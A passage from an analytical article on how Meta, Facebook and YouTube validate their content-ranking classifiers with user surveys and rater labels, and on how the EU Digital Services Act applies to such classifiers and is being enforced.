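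The online tests come closer to measuring that share. In experiments with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. If the 5.4% rise is relative to a starting point of 39%, the share of matching videos would have risen to about 41%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%.

Survey ratings are a good outcome to measure because they come from users and not from the classifier under test. But Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same survey question, so the ratings can't show whether matching interests is what users most want from a feed. Meta's post refers readers to a longer paper, but doesn't itself give confidence intervals, the length of the experiments, or results by language or country.

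Meta also uses the interest model at more than one stage. In the final ranking, it gives videos with high scores a modest boost and demotes those with low scores. The model's predictions also help choose candidates from the whole library, partly by serving as training labels for other models. If the interest model overrates a type of video, that type will therefore also be more common among the candidates, and the models trained on its predictions may repeat the error.

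### Which question should a survey ask?

Bakhshi and colleagues compared the interest question with two others. One asked whether a video was worth the user's time. The other, their own, asked how likely the user was to return to the platform to view more posts like this one. They used between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each question, from 18 countries, and tested whether adding the answer to a model improved its prediction of whether the user came back the next day.

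| Answer added to the model | Accuracy | AUC | AUC for users with little history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return for more | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference, but Meta says that the Reels model, which it trained on the interest question, improved retention. Both could be true. A ranking based on people's opinions of videos changes the whole set of videos they see, so it could affect retention even if a person's opinion of one video barely predicts what they do the next day.

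The question about returning may also succeed partly because the answers reflect users' habits and plans as well as the video. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" after watching almost anything. The researchers included 28 days of past activity in the model, which should remove much of this effect, but users also know about plans that their history doesn't show, such as a long flight the next day.

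To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict a favourable answer. Videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 get a fixed boost, which works like the caps described earlier, so a video scoring 0.99 gets the same boost as one scoring 0.77. Videos below 0.38 are demoted more the lower they score, and those in between are not adjusted.

The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted videos would get a favourable answer. They set the lower threshold for a precision of only 60%, so two in five demoted videos would be ones users wanted more of. The real figures are probably worse, because the researchers left neutral answers out of the training data. If they also left them out when they set the thresholds, and a fifth of the users shown a boosted video would have answered "neither likely nor unlikely", the boost's precision would be 64%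 instead of 80%.

In a 14-day experiment, the new ranking increased visits by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. If each user opened the app ten times a day, that would be one extra visit for every 24 users over the two weeks. "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reports of content by 1.36%. The published table contains only the significant changes, so readers can't tell how many other measures showed no significant change. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks can't establish long-run value.

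### Posts that users call "bad for the world"

A survey can also ask for a judgement about society, and those answers may conflict with the company's interests. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in the *New York Times* article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that Facebook had experimented with asking users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had a large audience. Facebook's engineers trained a model to predict the answers and used it to demote posts that users were likely to call bad.

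The first version of the ranking made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to an internal summary that the reporters saw. In a second experiment, the team demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. A larger number of objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but visits and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version. The article doesn't give the size of any of these effects.

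Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the reporters had no authority over decisions. His first point is compatible with the report, because a drop in visits can stop a change that has other merits without being the sole reason for the decision. His second point matters less for this experiment than for the article's other claims, because the account of the experiment rests partly on a written summary.

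Nothing in the report suggests that Facebook weakened the demotion because the classifier was inaccurate. A classifier that agreed more closely with the survey answers might not have helped, and could have reduced visits further if people enjoy some of the posts they consider bad for the world.

The platform may also have chosen the survey question for convenience. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, mention a claim by former Facebook employees that the company picked the "good for the world" wording because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. They point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. A correlation with existing measures is normally evidence of construct validity, but if the platform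 searched for wording that produced it, users' answers are no longer an independent reason to trust those measures.

### Do quality classifiers keep users?

Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. The participants generally believed that ranking partly by quality often makes people more likely to keep using a platform, even though it can reduce engagement at first. Quality here means a score for an item that is the same for every viewer, such as its clickbait or toxicity score.

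Two public examples show that the long-term effect of a ranking change can differ from its short-term effect. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking formula. After a month, they saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the rank of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change.

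A platform that had judged either change after a few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The same may be true of the "bad for the world" experiment, but these examples aren't enough to show it. Clickbait disappoints the people who click on it, which gives them a reason to leave, while someone who shares an angry rumour may be delighted with it and have no such reason.

Much of the workshop's evidence is private, and people who build quality classifiers have some reason to think well of them, but the participants were frank about the classifiers' limits. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated at only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. By the earlier formula for noise, choosing the top 1% of posts by such a score would achieve a fifth of the possible gain, compared with three quarters for a correlation of 0.75.

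A correlation of 0.2 understates how well a model predicts people's opinions, because one person's answer about one post is unreliable. If half of the variation in answers were noise, the correlation with people's settled opinions would be about 0.28. Several platforms also found that the same model's performance varied by type of content, for example between cats and politics, so a model with a modest average correlation can still barely work on the posts that matter most.

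Platforms can also use surveys to check the classifiers themselves. Meta has regularly asked users whether they experienced problems such as bullying or misinformation in the past seven days. A harassment classifier can miss an insult that only makes sense to someone who knows the history between two people, but the target can report it in a survey. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had made bullying less severe by users' own accounts, though no less common, so a classifier that only counted bullying posts would have shown no improvement.

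Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predictions of survey answers about individual posts, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in recommendations as "far from pervasive". In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that such predictions improve retention. Meta's two accounts from 2026 provide some evidence, but it comes only from the company itself.

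### Stars and borderline videos on YouTube

YouTube uses both users' answers and raters' labels, for different purposes. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 YouTube post by Goodrow, explains that users rate some videos from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings that other users would have given, and YouTube tests it on answers kept out of the training data. The post doesn't report how accurate the predictions are.

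Viewers can be satisfied by false videos, such as Goodrow's example of one that claims the Earth is flat. For such content, YouTube relies on outside raters to identify what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so. The raters judge, among other things, whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (2019), each rated video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors judge videos about medical treatments. YouTube then trains a classifier on the raters' consensus and applies it to the rest of the site.

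A label based on nine opinions is more reliable than those in most academic datasets. But using the consensus discards the disagreement, and YouTube gives no precision or recall for the classifier. Those figures matter because borderline videos make up only a fraction of 1% of what Americans watch on the site. Suppose they account for 0.5% of views, and the classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 70% of the views it flagged would then be of acceptable videos, whose creators would lose recommendations without having broken any rule.

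YouTube does publish a figure for the time Americans spent watching borderline videos it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. That time fell 70% between the beginning of 2019 and a four-week period in September and October, and YouTube made more than 30 changes that year. By March 2021, it had extended them to every country where it operates.

The 70% figure is therefore a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so it would also include any unrelated decline in interest in conspiracy theories that autumn. It doesn't cover videos that people found through search, links or their own subscriptions. YouTube doesn't explain how it counted viewing of borderline videos. If it used the classifier that demoted the videos, the drop may be overstated, for the same reason as the 91% drop in the X experiment.

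Language models may soon take over some of this rating. Participants in the 2024 workshop expected them to make quality scores cheaper and cover more content, and Meta says it is exploring them for its interest recommendations. Meta does not explain in its post how it would compare them with the present model. A language model can read a video's transcript or caption, which could help with new videos that have little engagement to learn from. But a persuasive description of a video doesn't show that a given user wants to watch it, so Meta would still need the survey answers.

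### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main legal means of getting better evidence. Several of its duties are relevant to classifiers, but some cover ranking more fully than others.

| Duty | Does it reach a ranking classifier? | Who gets the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report the accuracy and possible error rate of automated content moderation (Article 15) | Only if the classifier looks for illegal content or breaches of the platform's rules | The public |
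| Explain the main parameters of a recommender system (Article 27) | Yes, if the score is an important one | Users |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Yes, as part of the recommender system | The European Commission, and later the public |
| Explain how algorithms work and how the company tests them (Article 40(3)) | Yes | Regulators who ask |
| Give researchers access to data (Article 40(4) and 40(12)) | Possibly, for approved researchers who study systemic risks; others can request only public data | Researchers |

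The duties in the last three rows apply only to very large services, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The duty to publish error rates is the most relevant to validation, but on a plain reading it doesn't apply to the classifiers discussed in this section. The Act counts demotion as content moderation, so the duty seems to cover a classifier that demotes spam for breaking the rules. But YouTube's borderline videos by definition don't break its rules, and neither do videos that don't match a viewer's interests. Classifiers that demote these videos can reduce an author's audience as much as a spam filter would.

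The duty to explain parameters covers more classifiers but requires platforms to disclose less about each. A platform can tell users that it considers predicted interest without saying how often the prediction is wrong. Meta went somewhat further in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), releasing 22 "system cards" that describe how its feeds rank content and name some of the predictions involved. Users still need a prediction's error rate and its weight in the ranking to judge how it affects a feed.

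### Enforcement so far

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) lists three violations: the misleading blue checkmark, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and restrictions on researchers' access to public data. None concerned the accuracy of a ranking classifier, but access to public data helps researchers test one indirectly by giving them posts to label.

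The case also shows that little of what a regulator learns reaches outsiders. The Commission obtained internal documents from X but did not publish its decision; the US House of Representatives published it instead. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that when EU DisinfoLab, a research group, asked for the decision, the reply cited the commercial interests of the companies under investigation. The Commission also argued that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. That may be true, but when a decision is unpublished, outside researchers can't check the Commission's reasoning or reuse its evidence.

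More recent cases concern ranking more directly. In July 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook broke the law, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. In November, it reached a preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's "For You" feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission thinks that TikTok has not adequately assessed how its algorithm can lead people into a continuous stream of videos about subjects such as depression or body image, and that its safeguards don't work. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if the finding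 becomes final.

Testing videos one at a time would probably miss the harm the Commission describes. A classifier could correctly label each of 40 dieting videos as acceptable, and the 40 together could still harm someone with an eating disorder. To detect such harm, a platform has to measure what its most exposed users see, not just what the average user sees. Cunningham and colleagues cite an example from YouTube, where a change reduced the "unhealthy" content viewed by the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

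### What researchers can test for themselves

Without a platform's help, researchers can collect feeds from volunteers through a browser extension, as Milli and colleagues did, and have people label the posts. They can then estimate how much hostile content a feed contains, but they can't tell which posts a classifier misjudged, because its scores stay on the platform's servers. X's published code shows how the feed combines its predictions, but not how often those predictions are wrong.

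Perspective API, by contrast, let anyone submit a text and see its score. Outsiders used this access to discover that the API ignored the end of long posts and scored abuse in Hindi too low. But authors can also use open access to find wording that escapes detection.

Regulators could get most of the benefit without that drawback if independent raters labeled a sample of posts and the platform gave regulators its scores for those posts in confidence. For a score that depends on the viewer, like Meta's prediction of interest, the raters would have to be the users themselves. They could rate videos from their own feeds before the platform disclosed its predictions.
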